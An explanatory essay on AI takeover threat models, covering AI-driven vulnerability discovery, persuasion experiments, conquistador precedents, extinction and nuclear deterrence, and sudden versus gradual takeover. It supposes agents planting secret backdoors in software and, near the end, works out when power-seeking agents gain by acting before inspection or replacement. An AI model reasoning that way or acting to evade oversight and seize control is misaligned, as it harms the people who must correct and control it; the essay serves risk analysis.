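By mid-November, the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or roughly 1,400 out of 100,000. But if that share stays the same while the total more than doubles, the number of exploited flaws more than doubles too.

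Repairs have fallen behind discoveries. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Large companies can do better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own software before they release it, and once they repair a flaw, no attacker can use it. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and an owner who fixes 95% of a system's 1,000 flaws still leaves 50. The danger is probably greatest while AI is finding flaws in decades of old software faster than people can install the repairs.

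Defence could win in the long run, provided the agents that write and repair software are loyal. Patel mentions Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, who showed how a programmer could give himself secret access to machines running it. Agents that write most of the world's software would have many more opportunities to do the same.

### Persuading people

Agents that need human allies would benefit from being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text message with an AI system or a person. Elite debaters who had helped choose the topics and had three weeks' notice moved people 8.3 percentage points on average. AI moved people 4.6 points more than these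 debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is close to a direct test of what speed adds to human-level ability, because the AI was about as persuasive as very skilled people at a human pace and outperformed them at its normal pace. But the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

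AI also did better at persuading participants to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence a person, and AI by 21 pence. But five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Persuading people without their noticing is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be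 chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason was that 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added prompts to encourage talk about economics. But that can't be the whole explanation. On the study's broader scale of opinion, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). If all of it came from the 60% who did encounter the subject, the effect on them was about 0.057, less than a sixth of the 0.36 from an open conversation.

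These findings are reassuring about secret attempts to change the opinions of a whole electorate, but less so about a takeover that needs the help of only a few hundred officials, engineers or officers. Agents that work with such people every day could discuss relevant subjects with them openly and at length. But neither experiment tested whether AI could get someone to break the law or betray an employer. Shulman himself expects a lot of resistance and treats persuasion as one tool among several.

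### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes conquered large societies without being more intelligent than the people they defeated. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo describes three examples from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men in 1519, took the Aztec emperor hostage and captured the capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532 and seized its emperor at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had carried out a Portuguese plan to control strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

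Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had better weapons than their opponents, though not overwhelmingly better, and more experience of conquest and diplomacy. They weren't united, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo's later *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. A conqueror who gains allies this way doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else at once.

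Critics reply that the groups weren't really small. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Readers made this point in the discussion of Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system would have allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which an AI adviser to one side somehow ends up in charge.

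Barnett objected that disease mattered more than weapons or cunning. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and most of his court before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, and that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and gained important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. Even if disease had made the two American empires ten times weaker, he added, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat about times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long history books.

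The conquests also took longer than the famous battles suggest. The Spanish needed about forty years to secure Peru. In Mexico they initially ruled through local elites and took direct control much later. They also had decades of experience in the Americas before Cortés set out, and the Portuguese had been sailing down the African coast and building forts for more than a century before Afonso's campaign. People have a similar head start with AI, since they can study agents for years before the agents are strong enough to win.

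The three cases support the claim that a group doesn't need superior intelligence or most of the world's resources to win if its opponents are divided and underestimate it. They can't show how likely an AI takeover is, because they are all successes. Kokotajlo says perhaps a dozen other expeditions found little in the Americas and starved. Cortés and his men also had advantages that AI agents may lack, since the Aztecs couldn't switch them off and they could carry their own swords. The cases may be most useful as a warning to anyone thinking of helping AI agents against a human rival, because the Spanish broke their treaties with their local allies after winning and ruled them too.

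### Extinction and nuclear deterrence

Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, describes a RAND team's attempt in 2025 to work out how AI could kill everyone. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They found that extinction would be very hard to cause but couldn't rule it out. Detonating all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. Engineered diseases could plausibly kill everyone, but only if AI also reached the communities that isolated themselves, since a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. AI could also make the planet uninhabitable with very powerful greenhouse gases, if it got enough of them made without anyone stopping it.

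The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people.

Dominating humanity requires much less than exterminating it. Japan surrendered in 1945 with more than nine-tenths of its people still alive. Rulers can also depend on the people they rule, so agents could dominate humanity while still needing human workers to run power stations. People are numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed, which makes them hard to exterminate but doesn't prevent their governments from surrendering.

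Nuclear weapons may also limit how much power one AI-equipped country could gain over others. The former White House official Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez that deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. To destroy this capability in one strike, an attacker would have to find all of a rival's weapons, including submarines and mobile launchers. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* argues that AI probably won't end deterrence, though it could encourage arms races and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond. Pimpale (2026) argues, however, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could allow one country to disarm its rivals.

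The attacker needs almost complete success. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only 35%, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. If the chance for each submarine is 99%, the chance of destroying all ten rises to 90%. Shulman thinks AI may find submarines by interpreting sensor data better. Fast human-level agents could certainly analyse more of it, but they would still need enough sensors in the right parts of the ocean.

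Deterrence offers less protection against agents that have no country, because they may be running in the data centres of the government that wants to threaten them. Shulman adds that they may not mind losing individual copies as long as some survive with the means to rebuild industry. But rebuilding it would take technology far beyond today's. For now, a nuclear war would also destroy the power stations and chip factories that agents need.

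### A sudden attempt and a slow shift

An open attack gives people a common enemy and a reason to make large sacrifices. But a slow shift may never prompt anyone to think of calling the army, because each step looks like an ordinary business decision. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each human advantage would help in the two cases, and how it is likely to change.

| Human advantage | Against a sudden attempt | Against a slow shift | Over time |
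|---|---|---|---|
| Control of servers and electricity | Strong if people notice early | Weak, because owners profit from keeping agents on | Fades as agents spread and services depend on them |
| Agents' need for human labour | Limits what they can build and repair | Gives workers bargaining power | Fades as robots improve |
| Law and public office | Often too slow | Strong while people can still use them | Fades if governments need citizens less |
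| Ability to inspect and retrain agents | Can expose a plot before it starts | Helps owners keep agents obedient | May improve or fall behind |
| Loyal AI systems | Strong if they stay loyal and can act quickly | Can advise people, but also replace them | Depends on how developers train them |
| Large, dispersed population | Makes extinction difficult | Helps little | Lasts longest |

Agents that wanted power would often do better to wait, since several human advantages fade. But Shulman points out that newer models may replace them, or people may discover them, while they wait. Suppose some agents have a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in three years. If the risk of replacement or discovery is 30% a year, waiting gives them about a 21% chance overall, so they should wait. If the risk is 50% a year, that chance falls to 7.5%, and they do better to act now. Frequent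 inspections and replacements could therefore provoke attempts while people are still strong enough to defeat them. Agents have less reason to act early if the newer models share their goals, because they then lose little by being replaced.

Resistance after a takeover would be much harder. Patel noted that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted an American military with far better technology. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position but couldn't easily find and control individual fighters, partly because of legal and ethical limits. AI agents that ruled a territory could use its phones and cameras to watch everyone at once, and they might not respect legal or ethical limits. If he is right, people have to stop a takeover before it succeeds.

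Defending against one of the two dangers can also make the other worse. To stop a sudden takeover attempt by fast agents, governments may have to let loyal agents monitor networks, block attacks and shut down machines without asking first, which takes those decisions away from people. A government could reduce that risk by letting its agents isolate a suspicious system but not operate it, and by making their emergency powers expire after a few days unless people renew them.
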